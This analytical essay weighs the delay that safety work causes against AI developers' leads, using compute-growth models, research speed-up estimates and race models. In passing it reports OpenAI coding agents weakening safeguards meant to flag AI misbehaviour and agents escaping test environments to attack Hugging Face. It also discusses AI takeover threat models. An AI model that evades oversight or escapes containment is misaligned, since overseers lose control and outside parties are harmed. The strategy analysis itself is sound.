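With s = 20% and h = 4, the delay is 1.9 months in total, however long the diversion lasts. A developer whose compute quadruples every year had 80% of its present compute 1.9 months ago. If it diverts a fifth of its compute, it has as much left for capabilities research as it had then, so it follows its original path 1.9 months late.

The full delay builds up over time, at a rate that depends on λ. The table uses λ = 1 and λ = 0.45, the second of which is the exponent in Tadepalli's model of research at Anthropic.

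| Months of delay after | Simple estimate | λ = 1 | λ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 years | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 12 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| No end date | no limit | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The formula also applies to the earlier example of safeguard classifiers. If research compute quadruples every year, the initial 2.7% slowdown in software progress leads to a total delay of about 16 days.

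These are delays to algorithmic progress, and they apply equally to capability if the developer cuts compute for training runs by the same share. If it cuts only experiment compute and trains models as large as planned, capability is delayed less. Whitfill and colleagues quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which implies that slightly less than half of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms. On that estimate, cutting only experiment compute by a fifth delays capability by about 0.9 months.

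A temporary diversion causes an even smaller delay. With λ = 1, a developer that returns the compute after a year is 1.4 months behind at that point, but only ten days behind a year later, because the experiments it missed were small compared with the ones it can now run. By the same reasoning, a complete two-week stop to experiments sets algorithms back by two weeks at first, but by only three to eight days a year later. The model may understate the delay from short pauses, since it assumes that a larger budget can replace any experiment the developer missed.

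The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested how capability depends on training compute within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found a roughly steady relationship, with some sign that returns fall at larger scales, but they don't consider the result decisive. They also didn't test the equation for A, which the fixed delay depends on. The formula is still better than the simple estimate, which ignores the growth of compute.

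### When the delay keeps growing

The result depends most on whether compute keeps growing. The next table gives the eventual delay in months for four shares and three growth rates. The middle rate is close to the current growth rate of worldwide computing capacity.

| Share moved to safety | Compute grows 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
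| 20% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 9.1 | 21 |

If compute stops growing, the delay grows without limit. A developer that gives up a fifth of a constant compute budget takes 25% longer to make each further gain when λ = 1, and 11% longer when λ = 0.45. Over progress that would have taken two years with the full budget, it falls between two and a half and six months behind. The simple estimate is much more accurate in this case.

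A slowdown in compute growth is realistic. In the spending forecasts that Whitfill and colleagues took from OpenAI, the company's compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They calculate that, as a result, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. So moving the same share of compute to safety in 2030 would probably delay progress by more months than it would today.

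The delay is also longer if a shortage of researchers limits progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff to the equation, giving it a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33. They report that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute, so researchers moved to safety take longer to replace. If compute quadruples every year and the developer moves a fifth of both its researchers and its experimental compute to safety, the delay to algorithmic progress rises from 1.9 months to 3.5. It would be 5.7 months if researchers were the only limit, and would keep growing if the company also stopped hiring.

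The loss of lead time therefore depends on which staff are reassigned. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to its security and reliability teams after its own incidents. That probably delayed product features more than research. Moving 150 of the people who design its training methods would reduce its lead far more.

The model also assumes that compute limits research and that ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions rule out a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating. With such a loop, the growth rate never settles, so the derivation above no longer works. The delay still can't exceed 1.9 months if compute quadruples every year and progress depends only on compute and past progress, because the developer has the inputs it would have had 1.9 months earlier without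 the diversion. But as progress accelerates, a rival 1.9 months ahead has a larger and larger advantage in capability, so a diversion that made little difference at the start may cause the developer to lose the race.

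## Why a month of lead changes in value

A lead of the same number of months contains more progress when AI speeds up AI research. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the fastest rate in the earlier table, a three-month lead means having 24^(3/12), or about 2.2, times as much effective compute. If progress runs ten times faster, the same three months contain 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the factor is 24^(30/12), or about 2,800. With fifteenfold annual growth, a better default, the factor rises from 2.0 to about 870.

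The research speed-up is the number of months of research, at the earlier pace, that a developer does in one calendar month with AI help. A speed-up shortens some alignment delays but not others. A safety method that doubles the compute needed delays a developer by 2.6 months at 24-fold annual growth, but by only eight days with a speed-up of ten. A three-month test that people carry out at their own pace still takes three months, during which a rival makes 30 months of progress at the earlier pace.

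The lead can also change in length. Suppose each developer speeds up tenfold when its own AI reaches a certain level. The follower reaches that level three months after the leader and then repeats the leader's path, so it stays three months behind. But if both get the same AI help on the same day, perhaps by buying it from the same company, the follower needs only nine days to reach the level the leader had reached that day.

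### Two clocks

Capability research and safety research run on separate clocks, because AI may speed them up by different amounts. Some safety work may not speed up at all. People may have to watch a system in use for a fixed period, for example, or read one set of results before they can choose the next experiment. If the work would take W months at the old pace, a share q of it can't be accelerated, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, then it takes

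T = W × (q + (1 − q)/s) months.

If AI speeds up all safety work fourfold, twelve months of work takes three. If 30% of the work can't be sped up, that part still takes 3.6 months while the rest falls from 8.4 months to 2.1, for a total of 5.7 months. A greater speed-up would shorten only the 2.1 months, so the total can't fall below 3.6.

The table applies this to other speed-ups. The last column shows how much progress a rival would make during the time in the third column if its capability research sped up by the same factor.

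| Speed-up | Months if all the work speeds up | Months if 30% cannot | Rival's progress, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2× | 6 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 4× | 3 | 5.7 | 23 |
| 10× | 1.2 | 4.4 | 44 |

As the speed-up grows, the developer can more easily finish the alignment work within a lead that stays the same length in months. But finishing in time becomes harder if the lead is a fixed gap in capability, because the rival gains more capability before the work is done.

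### From faster researchers to faster progress

Published speed-ups often describe how much faster researchers work, which is more than how much faster research progresses. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt lists several things this could mean. On the most literal reading, the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI help but worked four times as fast. A weaker reading is that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. This measure overstates the benefit, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. METR (2026) tried to separate the two in a survey by asking about gains in speed and gains in value.

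Greenblatt converts the literal reading into progress with the formula

research speed-up = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is how many times faster staff work and C is how many times more compute they have for experiments. With the same compute, a fourfold gain in labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which AI help doesn't speed up. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

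The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt finds labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1. He also disagrees with Anthropic about the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be fortyfold if the survey is taken literally, while Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3-fold.

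He also doubts the fourfold figure. His own low-confidence estimate is 1.55, which makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd reaches the same 1.2 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A commenter on the Redwood Research post objected to imagining faster staff at all, arguing that even people working at several times their normal speed would write less code than people with AI do now, because they would spend more of their time on other things.

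### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher by October. These figures measure activity, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful raises them as much as one that finds a better training method.

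Success rates are more informative. In a second report under the same main title, on November 18, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied by type of task, from 25% for writing model-serving code to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices of task could explain part of the rise.

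The rates also leave out all the work that researchers don't delegate to agents. In the September data, high-level planning was a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. Interviewees for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement, though they credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping generate key ideas about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

One survey question can be used to estimate how much agents speed up research. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of the compute slows research to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its pace, so agents that make up for this loss speed research up by a factor of 1.17. The same calculation for headcount gives at most 1.32, because losing 40% of the staff does less harm than having everyone work 40% slower. Overall progress would then be 1.1 to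 1.2 times as fast. This is surprisingly low given the usage figures, but hypothetical questions are hard to answer well.

### Outside analyses of Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude investigated how staff carried them out. Separate copies of Claude then rated how automated each kind of task was. They found no work that Claude did fully autonomously.

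A share of work is hard to convert into a speed-up. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, so if the 26% took no human time, staff would get through the same workload about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Supervision takes some time, which lowers that figure, but Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which raises it.

METR researcher Kwa (2026), whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, starts from another Anthropic figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight.

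The result barely depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers spend less of their time coding, so for code to rise eightfold, each hour of coding must have become at least 23 times as productive. The time this frees for other work still raises output 2.75-fold. If code replaces other work well, researchers code nearly all day, each hour of coding is only about four times as productive, and output rises about threefold.

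The gain is uncertain because a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is 2.5, which Greenblatt's formula converts into overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence, unlike these calculations. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI help probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer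 goals.

Other causes can also produce a jump in scores. Todd thinks Mythos Preview's sudden improvement more likely came from an unusually large increase in training compute than from AI help. Anthropic attributed it to human research but published few details.

Controlled experiments would settle some of this, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025, although the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a follow-up failed because many developers refused to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the remaining sample understates the gain.

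METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had them make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

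| Evidence | How many times faster staff work | How many times faster overall progress is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers' hypothetical trades | 1.3–1.7 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Greenblatt's estimate (Redwood Research) | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's survey, taken literally | 4 | 1.75 |
| METR's assessment | not measured | 1.9, on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks |

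The overall speed-up at the leading labs in late 2026 was therefore probably between 1.2 and 2. At that rate, a three-month lead contains about three and a half to six months of progress at the old pace, far less than the 30 months in the tenfold example. A growth rate measured in 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave that year, so multiplying it by these factors would count that help twice.

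### Whether safety research keeps up

None of these figures measures safety research separately. OpenAI's September report warns that the company "cannot assume" safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Capability research also has more goals that a computer can score than safety research does, and Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in areas with such goals.

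However, according to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. If safety research depends more on labour, cheap AI labour should help it more. With a labour exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.55, a fourfold gain in labour makes research 2.6 times as fast instead of 2.1.

Using AI to speed up safety work assumes that developers can rely on what it produces. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. If people have to check all of the agents' safety work, the checking becomes part of the work that AI can't speed up. OpenAI has also put more people on safety work. Its tally of safety and alignment contributions grew by 77% between January and September, though this measures effort, not results.

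The ratio between the speed-ups in capability research and safety research matters more than either speed-up alone. If capability research becomes four times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, safety work that used to take twelve months takes six. In those six months, a rival makes as much capability progress as it used to make in two years.

### When safety costs the most

The amount of safety work needed may also change as AI becomes more capable. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the investment needed to avoid an existential catastrophe is low for early human-level AI, highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, and lower again for strongly superintelligent ones.

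He argues that the early cost is low because a system about as smart as a person has few ways to cause a catastrophe on that scale. It would struggle to build an independent power base, since setting up its own leading AI lab would take enormous compute and a large organisation that nobody noticed. It could try to steer its developer from within, but that would be much harder if the developer were looking for it.

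At the far end, Cotton-Barratt expects the technology to have matured. With help from moderately superintelligent systems, researchers would have worked out most of the theory of supervising minds smarter than themselves. They might be able to build systems that think only in safe ways and need little oversight. In the middle, systems are already dangerous but the theory is unfinished.

The middle period is also when capability and safety research are most likely to progress at different rates. Before it, people set the pace in both fields, so neither can get far ahead. After it, AI can automate almost any research, so the balance depends on where developers put their compute. During it, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to master capability research first, because simple metrics are easier to design there and because judging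 which directions are safe may take philosophical skill.

One reader objected to the assumption that stronger systems will acquire that skill, because AI does best where answers are clearly right or wrong, and philosophy has few such answers. The reader gave a 30% to 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers want would be philosophically competent by default. If the reader is right, safety costs may stay high long after the supposed peak. Cotton-Barratt replied that much of the benefit would come from a weaker skill, reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can yet test. He thinks alignment is much less likely to fail later if developers keep systems aligned until the systems have this weaker skill.

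He concedes that a new kind of AI could make the accumulated safety methods obsolete. The low cost at the far end also depends on developers having done the expensive work in the middle. The early part of the curve looks less reassuring since OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. EconoTimes mentions a Californian lawsuit over at least 80 escapes from OpenAI's test environments. These incidents weren't existential threats, so they don't refute him, but they weaken the idea that a lab will easily notice what its systems are doing.

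Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. If it is roughly right, a developer should save most of its lead for the middle period, when research will probably also be moving fastest. At a tenfold speed-up, capability gains that would once have taken a year take about five weeks. Three months of saved lead would more than triple that time, though people would still have to do some of the work at human speed.

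### Where a lead comes from and when it arrives

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy, argues that the size of a lead is a poor guide to whether a developer will give up time for safety, because the effect of a lead depends on how it came about. Suppose two developers would both reach a dangerous level of capability in month 36. If one of them speeds up and gets there in month 30, it has a six-month lead. If its rival instead slows down and gets there in month 42, the lead is also six months. A leader that uses its whole lead for safety has until month 36 in the first case and until month 42 in the second, so the second case gives the world six more months to prepare.

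Speeding up can be worse than this if rivals respond. They may learn from the leader which methods work, or decide to race harder. Stein-Perlman still considers a faster leader good on the face of it if it doesn't speed up the others, takes the risk seriously, and would stop before building something dangerous. A reckless leader wouldn't use even a long lead to improve safety.

For a given total of extra months, Stein-Perlman would rather have more of them near the end, when developers have systems close to the dangerous ones. Developers can then see what such systems are like, run experiments on them, and align the particular models they intend to use. A lead measured today is therefore mainly useful for forecasting the lead at that later point. An agreement to slow down early could backfire if chips pile up in the meantime and speed up progress near the end.

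Months near the end help only if developers use them to study the dangerous systems. OpenAI's September report gives two examples from its training restrictions. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing capacity for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. On August 7, OpenAI restricted the Astra model to more secure environments after seeing signs of critical hacking ability. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59%, and increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Shifting compute to other models may well have been safer, but it meant less time with the model that most needed study.

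### How followers respond

As noted earlier, a pause by the leader slows followers that copy it but not those that rely on their own research. As a rough approximation, if a share c of a follower's progress depends on copying the leader, a pause of P months costs the leader

lead lost = (1 − c) × P.

If half of a rival's progress depends on copying, for example, a two-month pause costs one month of lead.

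The formula doesn't show that a pause by the leader slows the follower only after a delay. Suppose a follower reproduces each of the leader's advances exactly five months later. When the leader pauses, the follower still has five months of earlier advances to copy, so it doesn't slow down at first and the gap in capability shrinks. If the pause lasts two months, the leader's next advance and the follower's copy of it both come two months late, so the lead is still five months. If the pause lasts longer than five months, the follower draws level and has to wait. A leader that sees its rival catching up during a pause therefore can't tell at first whether it is losing its lead for good.

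Theft can remove a lead much faster. A rival that steals a finished model's parameters gets the leader's capability at once, however many months the leader spent on it. Security work can therefore protect lead time as well as safety, even when it slows the leader's own research. Anthropic also seems to worry about leaking know-how. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

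Followers can also get the leader's research speed-up by buying its models. In METR's pilot, people with the newer model worked 1.8 times as fast as people with the older one. If that held for all research work, which is unlikely, a developer with the newer model would make overall progress about 1.25 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. A leader that kept such a model to itself for four months would then gain about a month on a rival that had only the older one.

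## Whether current leads would cover the costs

The argument that a leading developer can afford safety has four steps:

1. Making its system safe delays the leader by C months.
2. The leader is L months ahead.
3. C is less than L.
4. So the leader can make its system safe and still get there first.

The subtraction is sound, but both numbers are easy to get wrong. C has to be the total delay from the developer's safety measures, minus any delay its rival accepts for the same reasons. L has to be the developer's expected lead in internal models over its closest rival when the delay occurs, so a six-month lead today can't be counted against a redesign in 2028.

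Even if the lead is long enough for the safety work, that work makes only the leader's own system safe. A leader that spends four months of a five-month lead on safety finishes one month before a rival that took no precautions reaches the same capability. Being first helps if the leader can do something useful in that month, such as using its system to fix weaknesses that an unsafe one would exploit. If that takes three months, the leader can spend only two on safety beforehand.

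### Five costs and two leads

The table uses a lead of six weeks over the nearest American rival, in line with the earlier estimate of several weeks, and an American lead over China of three to nine months. The delays from extra training compute are based on an assumed growth in effective compute of between sixfold and fifteenfold a year. Those from the diversion to safety are based on an assumed growth in research compute of between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year.

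| Cost | Delay in months | Nearest American rival, 1.5 months behind | China, 3 to 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more training compute | 0.4–0.6 | Covered | Covered |
| A fifth of research compute moved to safety | 1.9–2.9, after several years | Not covered | Covered |
| Twice the training compute | 3.1–4.6 | Not covered | Covered if the lead is 5 months, but not if it is 3 |
| Ten times the training compute | 10–15 | Not covered | Not covered |
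| A year or more of safety research with capability work stopped | 12 or more | Not covered | Not covered |

A 10% overhead uses up about a third of the six-week lead. Diverting research compute takes time to have its full effect, so a leader could still be slightly ahead after a year and draw level with its rival in the second or third. If the nearest American rival is actually three months behind, the lead is long enough for the diversion but still too short for a doubling of compute. The entries for compute are also less certain than they look, because across the widest range of growth rates discussed earlier, a doubling uses up anywhere from two months to a year.

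An alignment cost of a year or more is plausible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. So the head of a leading company would like more time than any current lead provides. He also worried that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

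AI help might shorten such a programme to 5.7 months, as in the earlier example. The lead over China might cover that, though more progress would probably happen in each of those months.

### The nearest rival sets the limit

A leading American company that pauses alone can use only its few weeks' lead over its American rivals, even if China is much further behind. Carlsmith warns that a developer slowing down alone gets no more time than its lead provides. That may be very little if every company is racing, even if each one races only so that it can afford to slow down later.

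If the American companies slow down together, their leads over each other stay the same, and their lead over China limits how long they can slow down. Something like this happened in the late summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of an open letter that both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. But the pauses also followed security incidents at both companies, so they are weak evidence that rivals will slow down together without such incidents.

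Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He is right about commercial advantage if every competitor accepts the same delay. Preserving the American lead requires more, because a delay shared by all American companies still lets China catch up. Amodei's plan includes trying to coordinate with China and continuing export controls. He also concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

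How long the American companies could pause together depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying them. If half of it does, the earlier formula implies that a six-month lead would allow a year-long pause and a three-month lead would allow six months. Without any copying, the pause could last only as long as the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a 10% overhead, and probably for diverting a fifth of research compute, but a slowdown that delays progress by a year or two needs either a lot of copying or China's cooperation.

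Cooperation may be easier to sustain than people assume. Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many describe the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world order is also somewhere between the ones the two countries would impose.

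Suppose your country values an order that it leads at 1, an order that its rival leads at v, and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, rushing and getting there first is worth 0.5, while holding back and coming second is worth 0.4v, so your country should rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5. If both hold back and the value of the resulting shared order is halfway between 1 and v, holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is better than rushing whenever v is more than one ninth. Both countries can therefore hold back without a lead, as long as each expects the other to do the same. Carlsmith warns that this fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

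### Why an average lead misleads

Suppose a developer's lead is equally likely to be one, three or nine months. A four-month delay would be longer than the lead in two cases out of three, even though it is shorter than the average lead of 4.3 months. The possible nine-month lead raises the average, but it doesn't help a developer whose lead turns out to be one month.

Averages can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be half a month, two months or twelve, regardless of the lead. The average delay is 4.8 months, longer than the average lead, mostly because of the twelve-month case. Yet the lead covers the delay in five of the nine combinations of lead and delay. A developer should therefore estimate the probability that C is less than L. One that badly wants to stay ahead should plan for a lead at the short end of its range and a delay at the long end.

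A developer might not have to know in advance whether its lead is long enough. If it had four months of safety work to do, it could start, watch its rivals, and stop when one of them caught up. With leads of one, three and nine months equally likely, it would complete 2.7 months of the work on average. How useful that is depends on the kind of work. Two months of testing out of a planned four will still find some faults, but half a redesign may be useless. The developer also needs to know when a rival has caught up, which is hard when the rival's best model is kept internal.

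Uncertainty about how fast effective compute grows partly cancels out when the delay is compared with the lead. If the leader has three times its rival's effective compute and adopts a method that needs twice as much, it keeps a 1.5-fold advantage at any growth rate. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the delay is 4.6 months and the lead is 7.4 months. If it grows fifteenfold, the delay is 3.1 months and the lead is 4.9. The uncertainty cancels this way only if the lead is calculated from effective compute, and most published leads are based on release dates and test scores.

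### When costs add up and when they overlap

Compute overheads multiply, so the delays they cause add up. Methods that need 10% and 20% more compute together need 32% more. With sixfold growth, they cause delays of about 0.6 and 1.2 months, or 1.9 months if added before rounding. A developer that checks each safety measure separately can therefore approve every one and still lose its lead. For example, five overheads of 10% each together cause a delay of between two and three months, more than the six weeks in the table.

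When delays run at the same time, the total delay is only as long as the longest one. For example, if the security work behind Anthropic's postponed training run needed six weeks and the alignment work needed four, different teams could finish both in six weeks.

The delays from pausing a training run and from moving staff can also overlap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. It was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. While pretraining is on hold, some of those people would have had less to do anyway, so moving them delays the company less than usual. Once the run starts, their absence may slow the company further.

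Some delays shouldn't be added together because they reduce different leads. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The release pause shortens the lead in products, and the limit on staff use slows research.

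A small delay can also add up if it recurs with every model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 14-day wait that Anthropic will try out after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company won't use the model for research aimed at improving later models. If each new model makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast as it was with the previous one, the rough figure derived earlier from METR's pilot, then going without the new model for 14 days sets the company back about three days.

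Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. At the same speed-up, that would set a company back 12 to 18 days per model. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't would lose a six-week lead within three models, which is a good reason to want a law that binds every company.

### How large the cost might be

The case for small costs rests mostly on experience so far. RLHF made models more useful, careful refusal training seems to take weeks at most, and the safeguard classifier example came to 12 days. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz rejects this for more capable systems but agrees that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with current ones. If future systems are similar, safety work will add time to a process that already works, and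 a lead of a few weeks might cover much of that time.

Nate Soares of MIRI expects much worse. In July 2017 he listed 17 difficulties, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. The list concerns an imaginary company, DeepAI, that has rushed to build a general AI system from neural networks. The system isn't dangerous yet, but DeepAI could have it improving itself within a year if the company ignored the consequences. Soares asks what might force DeepAI to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

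Many of the difficulties come from not understanding how the system works. The company may want an alarm for forbidden kinds of thought but find that it can't recognise those thoughts or that they are scattered across many components. It may try to stop the system from thinking about deceiving people and find that the system can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. Components that balanced each other in a smaller system may also stop doing so as the system grows. Soares says several of the repairs, such as making the system easier to debug or hardening it against manipulation, would take many months.

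He calls the items highly disjunctive, meaning that any one of them could be enough to cause a long delay. If each had only a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the others, there would be an 83% chance of at least one and a 52% chance of at least two. If each also took four months to repair, and repairs were done one after another, the delay would more likely than not be at least eight months. These numbers are invented, and the real difficulties would often share a cause, so a single redesign might fix several. But the example shows how someone can think each item unlikely and still expect a total delay longer than most current leads.

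The published version adds that Soares and Yudkowsky expect alignment to add significant development time, and that a careful developer needs a lead of more than a year, counting ideas it has kept unpublished. According to its comments, it would also be a mistake to treat the list as a representative sample. The real difficulty would come earlier, when the developers might see that their system wants to kill everyone and have no idea how to change it. There is no obvious estimate in months for that difficulty, since nobody knows how long it would take to find a solution.

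Part of Soares's list is out of date. He worried that a system might understand people too poorly to ask sensible questions about what they want, but today's language models ask such questions fairly well. His worry about opaque systems still applies. The closest real event to what he feared is probably OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to abandon a training run and start again with more alignment measures, which might have delayed it by about a month. That is a far shorter delay than Soares feared, but OpenAI was not trying to align a superintelligence.

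The two views differ mainly over whether developers already have methods that will work on much more capable systems. If they do, the cost is an overhead, and the formulas can convert it into months. If they don't, the cost is the time needed to invent new methods, and today's overheads are almost no help in estimating it.

### A model that assumes the exchange rate

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that safety and capability can be measured on the same scale, so they didn't have to convert safety into months. Each team in their model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Raising s therefore lowers a team's score as much as reducing c by the same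 amount.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins without one, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore cuts its safety and wins whenever s is more than Δ/e. To prevent this, the leader chooses

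s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is at least e.

Converting this to months requires an assumption about how long full safety takes. Suppose it takes six months, the leader is six weeks ahead, and e is 0.5. The lead is then a quarter of the time needed for full safety, so Δ is 0.25 and s is 0.5. The leader spends three months on safety, twice its lead. It can do this because the follower also fears a disaster and spends six weeks on safety. The difference between them equals the lead, so the leader uses up all of it, and the chance of disaster is still 50%. If e is 1, the follower spends no time on safety, the leader spends only six weeks, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

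In this model, the leader has enough time for full safety when L is at least e × C. This is a weaker condition than the affordability argument's, which requires L to exceed C. If e is 0.5, a three-month lead is enough for six months of safety work. With a shorter lead, the leader uses up all of it and is still not fully safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about each team's capability can all increase the danger. In the two-team example, a follower that knows the size of the lead also knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. Public rankings of AI models may have a similar effect, though they also help a careful leader see how much time it has.

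The model provides little evidence about whether real leads are long enough, because the cost of full safety is an input. It also assumes a single winner and a leader that wants its lead only to win. A company that also wants to earn money from its lead would use less of it for safety.

### Anthropic's promise to use a significant lead

Anthropic has conditionally promised to spend lead time, in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and this version took effect on July 8. It still seems to be current. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the latest on November 6. On November 12, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on the policy's web page newer than an August risk report.

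The promise applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It can do so by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI's own contributions and in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

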